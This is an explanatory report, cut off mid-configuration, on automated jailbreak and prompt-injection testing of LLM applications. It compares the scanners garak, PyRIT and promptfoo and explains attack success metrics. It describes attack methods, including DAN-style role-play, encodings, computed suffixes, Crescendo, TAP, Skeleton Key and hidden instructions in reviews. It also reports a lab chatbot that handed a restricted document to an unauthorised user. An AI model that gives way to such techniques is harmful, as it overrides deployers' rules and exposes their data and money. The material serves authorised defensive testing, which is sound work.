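# Automated jailbreak testing of applications built on language models, and its use in authorised penetration tests

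## What is automated jailbreak testing, and how does it work?

Automated jailbreak testing uses software to send adversarial prompts to a large language model (LLM), or to an application that contains one, and to judge from the responses whether its restrictions held. An LLM is a program that takes in text and continues it. The companies that build LLMs train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. An organisation that puts an LLM into a product usually adds its own restrictions. For example, a bank may not want its assistant to discuss tax. A jailbreak is input that makes the model produce or do something that the company that built it or the organisation using it meant it to refuse.

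The tools have various names, including fuzzer, red-teaming framework and vulnerability scanner. This report uses "scanner" for all of them. Scanners are a new kind of software. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) described sixteen of them but knew of no earlier account of the design they share.

Scanning means running a tool's tests against a target and collecting what the tool flags. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and demonstrate exploitable weaknesses in a system, and testers may use a scanner as part of it. Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. In AI, it covers almost any deliberate attempt to bring out undesirable behaviour, by hand or by machine, whether or not that behaviour is a security flaw.

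### The parts of an LLM integration

An LLM integration is an application feature that passes input to a language model and uses its output. For example, an online furniture shop might put a support assistant on its website. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that runs the application and can authorise a test of it. The model belongs to a model provider, and the shop's server reaches it over the internet through the provider's API, an interface for programs.

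A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks about returning it. The server may first pass this message through a guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that checks the model's input, output or actions. The server then searches the shop's help pages for passages that seem relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and assembles one long text. The text begins with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to discuss only orders, deliveries and returns, and to pass any refund above 100 euros to a colleague. The retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new message follow.

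The model responds to this text with either an answer or a request to run a tool, which is a function in the shop's own code that, for example, looks up an order, issues a refund or sends an email. If the model requests a tool, the server runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The finished answer may go through a second guardrail before the web page displays it.

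NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many vulnerabilities in such applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The shop's rules, a help page and the customer's message all arrive in one long text, and nothing in its format forces the model to obey only the shop's rules. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

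The resulting damage depends on the application's other parts. An assistant without tools can at worst produce bad text, whereas one that issues refunds can lose money. If the page that displays the answer treats it as web code instead of plain text, whoever steers the answer can run code in a customer's browser. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a list for LLM applications whose entries match these parts fairly well. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection in first place and also includes excessive agency (which concerns tools), hidden context exposure (which includes exposure of system prompts) and improper output handling.

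### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that overrides the application's instructions, whether a user types it or someone hides it in content the model reads. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection works only by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model.

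Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if a human reader could not see the text, and FireTail (2025) quotes OWASP as calling jailbreaking a form of it. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the application's main user to get round restrictions on output, so it classes an instruction in somebody else's document separately, as indirect prompt injection.

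Much of the disagreement arises because the two terms classify attacks by different properties. "Jailbreak" refers to the result, in which the model does something it should have refused, while "prompt injection" refers to the method, in which text displaces the application's instructions. A customer who coaxes weapon-making advice out of the furniture shop's assistant has jailbroken it. A product review with a hidden instruction to email the reader's address to a stranger is prompt injection, though a model's safety training wouldn't normally block sending an email. A customer whose message makes the assistant drop its refund limit has done both. The difference affects who can fix the fault. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, published by Promptfoo, a company that makes a scanner, attributes prompt injection to the application's architecture and jailbreaking to the model.

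A scanner that types into the chat box has what NIST calls query access. To test hidden instructions, a tester also needs control of a resource, meaning the ability to change a document or web page that the application will read.

### Testing a model or testing an application

A scanner can send prompts directly to the model through the provider's API, which mostly tests the provider's safety training. It can also send them through the interface that customers use, where the system prompt, retrieved passages, tools and guardrails also affect the result. Neither test can replace the other, because a guardrail may block a prompt that works on the model alone, and the application may fail in ways that have no equivalent in the model alone.

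The lab application in NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* is a good example of the latter. It is a chatbot with two users and three tools, which fetch the weather, retrieve a company document and send an email. The administrator may use all three tools, but the test user may use only the weather tool. The application puts a note about the user's role and permissions in front of each message and relies on the model to enforce them; no code checks whether the user may call a tool. In one test, the test user asked for a file of contract rates and gave an ordinary business reason. The chatbot called the document tool and returned the file's contents, which were mock data. The request contained nothing that a provider's safety training would catch, and a scan of the model alone, without the application's roles or documents, could not have found the fault.

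Even so, much of the published data comes from testing bare models rather than the products that contain them. Brokman and colleagues, for example, ran their four scanners against four bare models. Their results are more useful for judging the scanners than for judging any particular deployed assistant.

### Why people automate the work

Manual testing is easy to start. A tester opens the chatbot, pastes in a prompt, rewords it and takes a screenshot. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026), an account of a tool from the security firm SpecterOps, describes how testers then forget which prompt produced which response, accidentally change the target's configuration between runs, or never send the plain request for comparison. Manual testing is also slow. Trying ten requests with each of twenty techniques takes 200 attempts, and sending each request once without any technique adds ten more. Running the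 full set five times takes 1,050 attempts, or 35 hours at two minutes each.

The repeats are necessary because the same input does not always produce the same output. Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. To measure how this affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (starting values for the random choices). Another model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests.

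Even at temperature zero, which switches off random choice, 5 to 12% of requests changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the labelling model.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single response matched the combined verdict of many responses. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. He recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where the right response is debatable. The exact rates may well differ for the large hosted models behind most commercial assistants. But a tester working from outside an application usually cannot see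 or set its temperature, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the next try will also fail.

### From prompt to score

Brokman and colleagues found that all four scanners they examined have the same basic parts: a target, a set of attackers that supply prompts, an evaluator paired with each attacker to label the responses, and a report. A harmless jailbreak attempt on the furniture shop's assistant shows how these parts work together. It tests the rule that the assistant discusses only orders, deliveries and returns.

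The tester first connects the scanner to the target. Connecting to a bare model requires an API key and a model name. To connect to the shop's assistant, the scanner has to imitate the web page by logging in as a test customer, sending messages in the format the server expects, keeping the session open and extracting the assistant's answer from the server's reply.

The next part is the intent, which is what the tester will try to obtain. In this example, it is a four-line poem about autumn. In a real test, it might be another customer's address or an answer to one of several hundred harmful requests from a public dataset.

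The scanner then sends the intent as it is, with no jailbreak technique, to establish a baseline. The assistant declines and offers to help with an order. If it had written the poem, there would be no restriction to defeat, and a later success could not be credited to a jailbreak technique. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a well-known study in which 31 to 52% of the "harmful" requests succeeded without any technique, depending on the model. Some of these requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions. A baseline catches such cases early by showing which requests the assistant doesn't refuse.

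The scanner then applies a technique, which transforms the request. NIST sorts manual techniques into two groups by the weakness they exploit. Some use role-play or an instruction about how the answer must begin to make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training hardly covered, such as an unusual encoding. NIST also describes optimisation-based attacks, in which a program searches for strings of characters that make the model more likely to comply. The search may need access to the model's internals, but strings that work on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too. For the poem, the scanner picks role-play and places the request in a small fictional scene.

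The assistant replies that it can only help with orders, then writes four lines about autumn anyway. The scanner records the intent, the technique, the final prompt, the full response and the target's settings. Testers need this record to repeat the attempt after a fix or to show a sceptical colleague what happened.

The evaluator scores the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two families of evaluators. Rule-based evaluators look for fixed patterns, such as stock refusal phrases. They are fast and cheap, and they give the same answer every time. Model-based evaluators give another LLM the prompt, the response and written criteria. The two could easily disagree on the autumn poem, since a rule that looks for refusal phrases would find one in the first sentence and return 0, while a model asked whether the response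 contains a poem would presumably return 1. Such disagreements are common enough to change a scanner's results substantially.

Suppose that the label is 1. The scanner stores it, goes on to the next combination of intent and technique, and at the end adds the labels up into an attack success rate (ASR). In the form that Erez and colleagues give,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, y_i)$$

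where $x_i$ is the prompt of attempt $i$, $y_i$ is the target's response, $E$ is the evaluator's label (0 or 1) and $N$ is the number of attempts. If 14 of 200 attempts receive a 1, the ASR is 7%. Some tools print the reverse, the share of tests that the target passed, which here would be 93%. The report usually breaks the figure down by technique and by type of request and attaches the recorded conversations, so that a reader can check whether the 14 successes really are successes.

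### Stored prompts, live prompts and the multi-turn loop

The prompts can come from a file that somebody wrote or generated beforehand, which the scanner replays. Brokman and colleagues call such attacks static. Replaying the prompts takes little effort, and because they stay the same, a deployer can run them before and after a change to the system prompt and compare the results. The drawback is that the file contains nothing about furniture or this shop's refund limit.

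Alternatively, a second LLM, called the attacker model, writes the prompts during the test. The tester can give it a description of the application and a list of what the application must not do, and it tailors its prompts to them. This method costs more, and no two runs are quite the same because the attacker model's output varies too.

The evidence on which approach breaks more targets is poor. In the comparison by Brokman and colleagues, scanners that rely on stored prompts reported higher success rates. Garak, one such scanner, reported 39 to 73% for its jailbreak prompts, while PyRIT, which relies on an attacker model, reported 7 to 30%. However, each scanner used its own requests and evaluator, so the gap may have little to do with where the prompts came from.

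An attacker model can do one thing that a file cannot, which is to react. In a single-turn test the scanner sends one prompt, gets one response and is finished. In a multi-turn test it carries on the conversation, and the evaluator acquires a second job. After every response its verdict settles whether the attempt has succeeded and, if it has not, whether to continue. In outline:

```
function run_attempt(intent, target, attacker, evaluator, max_turns):
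    conversation = empty list
    verdict = none
    repeat up to max_turns times:
        prompt   = attacker.write(intent, conversation, verdict)
        response = target.reply(conversation, prompt)
        add prompt and response to conversation
        verdict  = evaluator.judge(intent, conversation)
        save prompt, response and verdict
        if verdict is "success": return 1
        if verdict is "give up": return 0
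    return 0
```

The test is single-turn if `max_turns` is 1, and static if `attacker.write` only reads the next line of a file. Some iterative techniques keep the loop but start a new conversation for each attempt, so earlier failed attempts are in the attacker model's context but not in the target's.

Evaluator errors do more harm in this loop than when judging a single response. A false "success" ends the attempt before a jailbreak has worked, while a false "failure" makes the attacker model revise a prompt that had already worked.

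In a small lab test by NVISO, the first run used no iterative technique and broke the chatbot in about 13% of the test cases, after the tester corrected the evaluator's labels by hand. The share rose to about 27% with an iterative technique. These percentages imply a suite of only fifteen cases, so the rise is from two breaks to four and could be due to chance.

### What an attack success rate counts

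The pseudocode returns a single label for a ten-turn conversation, so the conversation counts as one attempt even though the target received ten prompts. This is reasonable, but another scanner could count each prompt as an attempt and also report the result as "ASR".

The same problem arises when requests are repeated. Suppose the 14 successes in 200 attempts fall on six of the ten requests. The ASR is 7% per attempt, but 60% per request if a request counts as broken once any of its twenty attempts has worked. Both figures are correct for the same log. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that research papers mostly report the per-request figure, often without making clear how many attempts each request got.

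The number of tries matters a great deal. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A prompt that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. For a deployer, this may be a more realistic figure than the 5% single-try rate, because an attacker can usually try again. It is a poor basis for comparing techniques unless each technique and the baseline had the same number of tries.

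Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repeated tries can raise the success rate. They sent the 160 requests from the study with the high baselines, without any jailbreak technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the safest models in that study. A single try per request had given a success rate of 31%. With fifty tries each, at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best technique in the original study had reached 88% on that model, also with about fifty tries. The two teams used different evaluators, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of that technique's apparent effect may have come from the repeated tries.

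## How do garak and PyRIT work?

garak and PyRIT are free, open-source scanners written in Python. Both have the parts that Brokman and colleagues found in every scanner they examined, but their makers built them for different jobs. garak is mostly a ready-made scan, which a tester points at a target and leaves to run. PyRIT is mostly a set of parts from which a tester builds an attack, though recent versions include ready-made scans too.

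Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, which finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. At the time, red teamers learned about new attacks largely from Twitter and Discord, and published research code often needed a lot of work before it would run against another model. garak collects such attacks in one place so that security staff without a background in machine learning can run them. Three of the paper's five authors worked at the chip company NVIDIA, which now maintains the tool with outside contributors, according to the project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*.

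Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI products by attacking them, developed PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it explained that Counterfit, its existing tool for attacking older kinds of machine learning, didn't suit generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). The team automates routine tasks and uses the results to find risky areas that deserve more attention. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team's account of its work, describes a shift from fully manual probing to "red teaming supported by automation".

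The two projects use different names for similar parts:

| Part | In garak | In PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the target | generator | target |
| Source of prompts | probe | dataset and attack |
| Change to a prompt before sending | buff | converter |
| Component that labels a response | detector | scorer |
| Plan for a run | harness | scenario |
| Record of a run | report and hit log | memory |

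Confusingly, garak also has a component called an evaluator, which only adds up the detectors' labels.

### Probes, detectors and buffs in garak

A probe is code designed to trigger one kind of failure. In June 2026, the README for version 0.15.0 of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* listed 21 families of probes, including one that only sends an empty prompt as a test. The `dan` family tells the model to play a character without restrictions. The `encoding` family disguises the request in another text format, `gcg` appends a computed string of characters, and `grandma` uses sentimental role-play.

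Many of the families have little to do with jailbreaks. `leakreplay` tests whether the model will recite its training data. `packagehallucination` prompts the model for code and checks whether the code relies on software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could register a missing name and publish malware under it. A single failure rate for a full garak scan would therefore mix quite different faults.

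By default, garak works through the probes one at a time. The harness, which controls the run, loads a probe and collects its prompts. If the tester has switched on a buff, it produces variants of each prompt, such as a paraphrase, a lower-case version or a version translated into another language and back. The generator sends every prompt to the target several times (ten by default, according to the README) and records the responses. The harness then runs the detectors that the probe's author recommended, and the evaluator calculates the pass rate. garak's *Managing it* describes another harness, which runs every selected detector on the output of every selected probe. This may catch failures that a probe's author didn't expect, but it also pairs probes with unrelated detectors.

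garak can run several detectors on the same responses, so two failing lines in the results can come from one set of prompts and even from the same bad response. In the example run in garak's *Reading the results*, a keyword detector runs on twenty responses that other detectors have already checked and flags three of them, a failure rate of 15%.

Keyword detectors are narrow. For example, those for the `dan` probes look for phrases indicating that the model has taken on the unrestricted character. A model could output such a phrase and still refuse the request, or comply without outputting one. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors catch only known problems, so garak also uses classifiers, models trained to recognise one type of output, such as toxic text.

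Most probes replay a fixed list of prompts, but a few adapt to the target. The `atkgen` family uses an attacker model, a version of the small language model GPT-2 trained on conversations in which people had provoked another model into toxic replies. Derczynski and colleagues ran it against seven models in conversations of five exchanges each. All seven produced some toxic text, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The test was small, with ten or twenty conversations per model (the paper gives both numbers), and the models are now old. The developers couldn't get full results for an eighth model, from Cohere, because its API rejected the attacker model's toxic prompts. The README for version 0.15.0 still describes `atkgen` as a prototype, and it still tests only for toxicity.

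### Connecting garak to a web application

garak has built-in connections to many model providers. To reach an application such as the furniture shop's assistant, a tester can use its REST generator, which sends ordinary web requests. A short configuration file describes the format that the server expects:

```
{
  "rest": {
    "RestGenerator": {
      "uri": "<address of the shop's chat endpoint>",
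      "method": "post",
      "headers": {"X-Authorization": "$KEY"},
      "req_template_json_object": {"message": "$INPUT"},
      "response_json": true,
      "response_json_field": "answer",
      "request_timeout": 60
    }
  }
}
```

garak puts each prompt in place of `$INPUT` and a secret key from the tester's computer in place of `$KEY`. It then reads the assistant's response from the `answer` field of the server's reply. The garak documentation lists further settings for proxies, client certificates and error codes. If the server returns code 429, which means that it has received too many requests, garak tries again. The default timeout is 20 seconds, which may be too short for an assistant that looks up an order before it answers, so the example raises it to 60.

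None of the listed settings logs in, renews an expired session or opens a new conversation between prompts, which can distort the results. If the shop's server keeps one running conversation per customer, the two-hundredth prompt arrives in a conversation that already contains 199 attacks, and the assistant may refuse it only because of those earlier attacks. A tester who needs to control sessions has to extend the REST generator with Python code.

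Suppose the connection works and the tester wants the four-line poem about autumn, which the shop's rules forbid. None of the 21 families tests for this, because a poem is a failure only if the deployer has banned poems. Derczynski and colleagues make the general point that a model has no failure modes if there is no policy for it.

The tester therefore writes one probe with the plain request and another with the role-play version, so that the report shows the baseline separately. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, a new probe should state its goal, the behaviour it tries to elicit, a reference for the technique and the categories it belongs to. The tester also needs a detector for the poem. A rule that looks for four short lines in a row would catch it, but would also flag a list of four delivery dates. Once the probes and the detector exist, garak can send the prompts, apply the detector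 and record the results unsupervised.

A request for software product keys would take much less work. It is in the catalogue of behaviours that garak uses for context-aware scanning, a newer feature that separates the technique from the intent. A tester can combine this intent with the `grandma` role-play in a single command. If they don't name an intent, garak uses the catalogue's whole safety branch, which could make the run much longer than expected.

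garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026". Its design includes a baseline for each behaviour. The developers don't yet have complete tests for all the behaviours, so for now a careful tester still sends the plain requests separately and compares the results.

### Reading a garak report

A garak run produces a detailed log, a hit log and a summary web page. The detailed log contains each prompt with the target's responses and the detectors' results. The hit log contains only the attempts that a detector labelled successful. Testers can look for false alarms in the hit log, but they have to sample the detailed log to find successful attacks that the detectors missed.

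The results also include a measure called hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. For a prompt with $n$ responses, of which $c$ were hits, the usual estimator is

$$\mathrm{hit@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses, drawn at random from the $n$, contain no hit. garak averages the result over all prompts. If each prompt gets five responses, one of which is a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. Including the number of tries in the measure's name addresses part of the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues raised, but hit@5 in one report still can't be compared directly with hit@10 in another. According to garak's *Reporting* documentation, the digest in the detailed log gives some scores as pass rates, where higher is better, but gives hit@k as a hit rate, where higher is worse.

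When at least 30 responses are available, garak adds a confidence interval to the attack success rate. It uses the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. In the documentation's example, the rate is 45.2% and the interval runs from 40.5% to 50.3%. The calculation accounts for the detector's errors if somebody has measured them. Otherwise garak assumes the detector is perfect, and the interval may look far more precise than it is.

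The web page also gives a relative score, which compares the target with a collection of other models that NVIDIA has tested:

$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the target's pass rate, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates in the collection. A positive score means the target did better than average. Suppose the models in the collection pass 40% of a probe's tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A target that passes 60% gets a $Z$ of 2 and counts as excellent, although four in ten attempts still succeed. The absolute rate is probably more useful to the shop, since its customers won't be comparing the assistant with other models.

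garak converts both kinds of score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A group of probes gets the grade of its worst member, because an average could hide an important failure. The drawback is that one unreliable detector can pull down the grade of a whole group. Derczynski and colleagues thought it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because testers configure each run differently. A relative score makes more sense for an unmodified probe and detector than for a run that the tester has customised.

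### The parts of PyRIT

The project page for version 1.2.1 of Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface called CoPyRIT and a Python framework for building custom attacks. PyRIT can target a model's API, a web service or a page in a real browser, which it controls with an automation tool called Playwright. Testing through the browser is probably slower than calling the server directly, but the prompts take the same route as a customer's messages. In the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a member of Microsoft's team recommended testing through the customer's interface. Otherwise, a tester may probe the wrong version of the model or miss faults in the code around it.

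PyRIT can pass a prompt through converters before sending it. Microsoft's *User Guide* lists converters for text, audio, images and video. Some make simple changes, such as swapping characters, while others use a language model to rewrite the prompt. A tester can apply several in sequence, for example by paraphrasing a request and then turning it into an image.

An attack is the strategy that determines what to send and when. In the simplest case, it takes one prompt, applies the converters, sends the result to the target and passes the response to a scorer. The scorer may return true or false, a category or a rating on a scale. PyRIT stores the conversations, scores and results in its memory, a database that is either on the tester's computer or shared in Microsoft's cloud. A shared database lets testers on the same engagement look up each other's attempts.

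PyRIT also separates the intent of an attack, which it calls the objective, from the prompts used to pursue it, much as garak now separates intent from technique. A jailbreak prompt often disguises its purpose, so, as Microsoft's *Releases* explains, the scorer can judge the response better against a plain statement of the objective than against the prompt.

### Building a multi-turn attack in PyRIT

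To try to get the autumn poem from the shop's assistant, the tester connects PyRIT to the assistant and writes the objective as one plain sentence. The tester also chooses an attacker model to write the individual prompts, defines the scorer's criterion and sets a maximum number of turns.

PyRIT then runs the usual multi-turn loop, in which the scorer may use another language model to check whether each response contains a poem about autumn. PyRIT stores every message and score in its memory under the same conversation number.

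The tester can change the strategy without rewriting the rest of the campaign. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the objective in small steps, so an attack on the shop's assistant might begin with questions about garden furniture and gradually move to the seasons. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several lines of attack in parallel and drops the least promising. PyRIT also includes single-turn attacks, such as role-play and Skeleton Key, which is an attempt to persuade the model to amend its safety rules.

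How well a strategy works depends on the target. For example, a strategy that withdraws a refused message and tries another needs control over the conversation history. A tester who calls a model directly has this control because the program sends the history with each request. The shop's server probably keeps the history itself, so the assistant would still have the refused message in its context.

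Testers can also choose the wrong scorer. According to Talk Python, PyRIT testers combine scorers, for example by requiring that a response is not a refusal and that a judge model found violent content in it. This removes some false alarms, but a similar combination could miss the poem if the assistant declines first and then writes it anyway. It would be better to check only whether the response contains the poem.

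### Where a person can step in

PyRIT can run unattended, but it gives testers more places to use their own judgement than garak does. In CoPyRIT, a person can talk to the target directly and review the results in a browser. Microsoft's documentation from April 2025 also lists a converter that lets a person intervene before a prompt is sent, and a scorer that leaves the verdict to a person.

Human scoring is slow, so it makes most sense for new or ambiguous kinds of harm. The *Talk Python* episode's summary warns that an automatic judge with 80% accuracy creates "false confidence". In a multi-turn attack, a person can also correct a wrong verdict before it misdirects the rest of the conversation.

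With garak, testers do most of their work before and after the run. They choose the probes and detectors, start the scan and later read the logs. This is convenient for an overnight scan of a test system, but less suitable when an unexpected response should change the next question, unless the tester is willing to stop and write a new probe.

### Choosing between them

garak is easier to start with. It installs with one command, and a scan of a hosted model needs little more than a model name and an API key. PyRIT's setup takes longer, because the tester has to store credentials for the target and often also for an attacker model and a scoring model. The Microsoft setup guide adds a configuration file that registers targets, scorers and datasets for the command-line scanner. Once the target is a web application, the gap narrows, since in both tools somebody has to work out the server's message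 format and how its sessions behave.

The time and fees for a run depend mostly on how many messages it sends and how many models it uses. A garak scan with 500 prompts and ten responses to each sends 5,000 messages to the target. At three seconds per message, this takes a little over four hours if garak sends them one at a time. Keyword detectors add no model fees. A PyRIT campaign with 100 objectives and up to ten turns for each sends at most 1,000 messages to the target, but it may also make 1,000 calls to the attacker model and 1,000 to the scoring model.

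The cost of a conversation grows faster than its number of turns. If a model receives the whole conversation with every message and all exchanges are equally long, it processes about 55 exchanges' worth of text over ten turns, compared with ten for ten separate prompts. A strategy such as TAP costs even more because it follows several lines of attack at once. In an application test, the deployer pays for the target's share of the processing.

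garak's scans are easier to repeat because most of its prompts are fixed, as long as the shop keeps the same version of garak and allows for the target's randomness. There are exceptions. The detector for non-existent software packages consults live package registries, so a result can change because somebody has registered a name in the meantime, even if the target gives exactly the same answer.

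PyRIT can also replay stored prompts, but an attacker model's prompts vary from run to run. Replaying a successful conversation after a fix is also unreliable, because its later messages respond to what the old version of the assistant wrote. A good record is therefore especially important. Besides PyRIT's memory, penetration testers can use an intercepting proxy, which sits between the scanner and the target and records the traffic. *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, published by the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends logging all requests so that testers can reproduce successful attacks. It also warns that slow responses can exceed the proxy's timeout and cause misleading errors.

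Old PyRIT scripts may need repairs too. The component called an "orchestrator" in Microsoft's January 2025 documentation is called an "attack" in later versions, and the release notes describe other changes. A tester who wants to repeat a campaign a year later should save the PyRIT version with the code.

Multi-turn attacks are much easier to build in PyRIT, which has several strategies for them. Language support is harder to compare. In 2024, garak's probes were all in English. By August 2026, the NVIDIA documentation included a page on translation support. Even with translated prompts, an English keyword detector will miss a Dutch answer unless the answer is translated back into English. In PyRIT, a tester can write objectives in another language or have a model translate the prompts, but the scorer must be able to assess responses in that language. With either tool, a native speaker should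 check a sample.

Testers can extend both tools. A new garak probe fits into the existing scan and report, so writing one is a good way to preserve a known attack for later tests. PyRIT gives the programmer more freedom to change the order of events or involve several models, but that freedom also makes it easy to build a campaign whose results can't be compared with those of other campaigns.

Neither tool decides what an application should be allowed to do. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) criticises garak and PyRIT for requiring an operator to configure them, and presents an AI agent that takes objectives in ordinary language instead. The paper promotes its own competing product, but the complaint about manual configuration is fair. Somebody would still have to tell such an agent that the shop's assistant may issue a refund of 90 euros but not one of 110.

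This limitation matters most for faults in the surrounding application. Derczynski and colleagues exclude problems such as insufficient access controls from garak's scope. The NVISO chatbot that gave contract rates to an unauthorised user had this kind of fault. A standard garak scan has no information about which user may read which document. A tester using PyRIT could make obtaining the document the objective, but would first have to know that it exists and that the test user shouldn't see it.

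Garak is the better starting point for a broad scan of known techniques, especially one that a deployer wants to repeat after every update. PyRIT is the better choice for a custom campaign against a particular rule, a long conversation or an interface that only works in a browser, if somebody on the team can write Python. Many testers could reasonably use both, scanning with garak to find techniques that deserve attention and then pursuing those with PyRIT. PyRIT can also do some of the scanning, since Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes a ready-made set of encoding tests inspired by garak.

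## Which tools write tests for one particular application?

The prompts stored in a scanner such as garak mostly attack restrictions that many models share, such as those on toxic text. A deployer may also have rules of its own, such as a shop's rule against refunding 110 euros. That refund harms nobody, and another shop might allow it, so neither a model's safety training nor a general list of jailbreaks is likely to cover the rule. Some scanners therefore have a language model write tests from a description of the application.

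### Why generic prompts miss business rules

A generic prompt usually doesn't request anything the business has forbidden. Even if the application breaks a business rule during a generic scan, the evaluator may not detect the violation, because it checks for other kinds of failure.

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar et al., 2025) measured how much a general safety filter misses. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write policies for 300 imaginary deployments in 30 industries. A typical policy might forbid a learning platform's assistant from editing students' essays, which most models readily do. The researchers took 1,100 prohibitions that an evaluator could check from the conversation alone and sent six models requests that clearly went against them. When the system prompt left out the policy, 10 to 19% of responses clearly violated it. A content filter trained on harms such as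 violence and abuse flagged at most 0.4% of the responses.

Adding the policy to the system prompt reduced clear violations to between 0.2% and 3.9%. The researchers then let an attacker model plan up to five strategies for each rule, with up to seven turns per conversation. At least one strategy worked against GPT-4o for 25% of the rules, and against Qwen3 8B, the weakest of the six models, for 84%. Some of this increase may come from the extra tries, but conversation length alone seems to matter little. Only one model did noticeably worse on a fixed script of a few permitted requests followed by a prohibited one than on a single request.

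The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4.1 also judged the responses. On a small sample, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.51 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.73.

The assistants in that test had no tools. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, attacked customer-service agents that must apply strict rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations. In airline tasks with GPT-4o, attacks written with knowledge of the policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 35% for a generic jailbreak prompt. Newer models may well resist both better, but it makes sense that knowing the policy helps. A dishonest customer of the furniture shop might get a refund just by lying about when the table arrived, because the assistant's rules would then appear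 to allow it. A general collection of jailbreak prompts is unlikely to include this kind of ordinary fraud.

### From a description to a verdict

To write useful tests, a scanner needs a description of what the application is for, who uses it, which data and tools it can reach, and what it must not do. For the furniture shop, the description would include the refund limit and the fact that customers log in.

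The attacker model uses this description to write messages that a real customer might send, and the evaluator uses it to decide whether the response broke a rule. A gap in the description can therefore weaken the test and make the verdict wrong. For example, if it doesn't mention that customers log in, the evaluator may report a privacy breach when the assistant tells a customer the delivery address on their own order. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the description the most important part of the configuration and names insufficient detail as the main cause of false positives.

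The rules have to be specific enough for the evaluator to tell when one has been broken. Promptfoo's *Policy Plugin* recommends naming the protected action or data, the limit and any exceptions, and gives "Respect customer privacy" as an example of a less useful rule. "Be careful with refunds" is also too vague. If the rule is "Do not issue a refund above 100 euros, even if the customer says that a manager has approved it", the attacker model can try to get a larger refund and the evaluator can check whether the application issued one.

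Someone still has to find out the rules, and in many companies some are spread across training manuals while others are known only to employees. promptfoo can suggest rules based on the description, but a model can't infer that this shop's limit is 100 euros.

According to Promptfoo's documentation, a refusal, an evasive answer or an irrelevant one counts as a pass unless the rule requires a response. An assistant that refuses every refund would get a perfect score on the refund rule, so the shop also needs ordinary tests to check that customers with valid claims get refunds.

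### Plugins, strategies and graders in promptfoo

promptfoo is a free command-line tool for testing applications built on language models, with a web page for reading the results. A plugin determines what failure to look for, and a strategy determines how to deliver the request. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counted 157 plugins in February 2026, in categories such as brand protection, legal compliance and access control. The strategies include encodings, role-play templates, and multi-turn methods such as Crescendo.

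A tester describes the whole test in one configuration file. A short version for the furniture shop could look like this:

```
targets:
  - id: https
    label: furniture-assistant
    config:
      url: '<address of the chat endpoint>'
      method: 'POST'
      headers:
        'Content-Type': 'application/json'
      body:
        message: '{{prompt}}'
      transformResponse: 'json.answer'

redteam:
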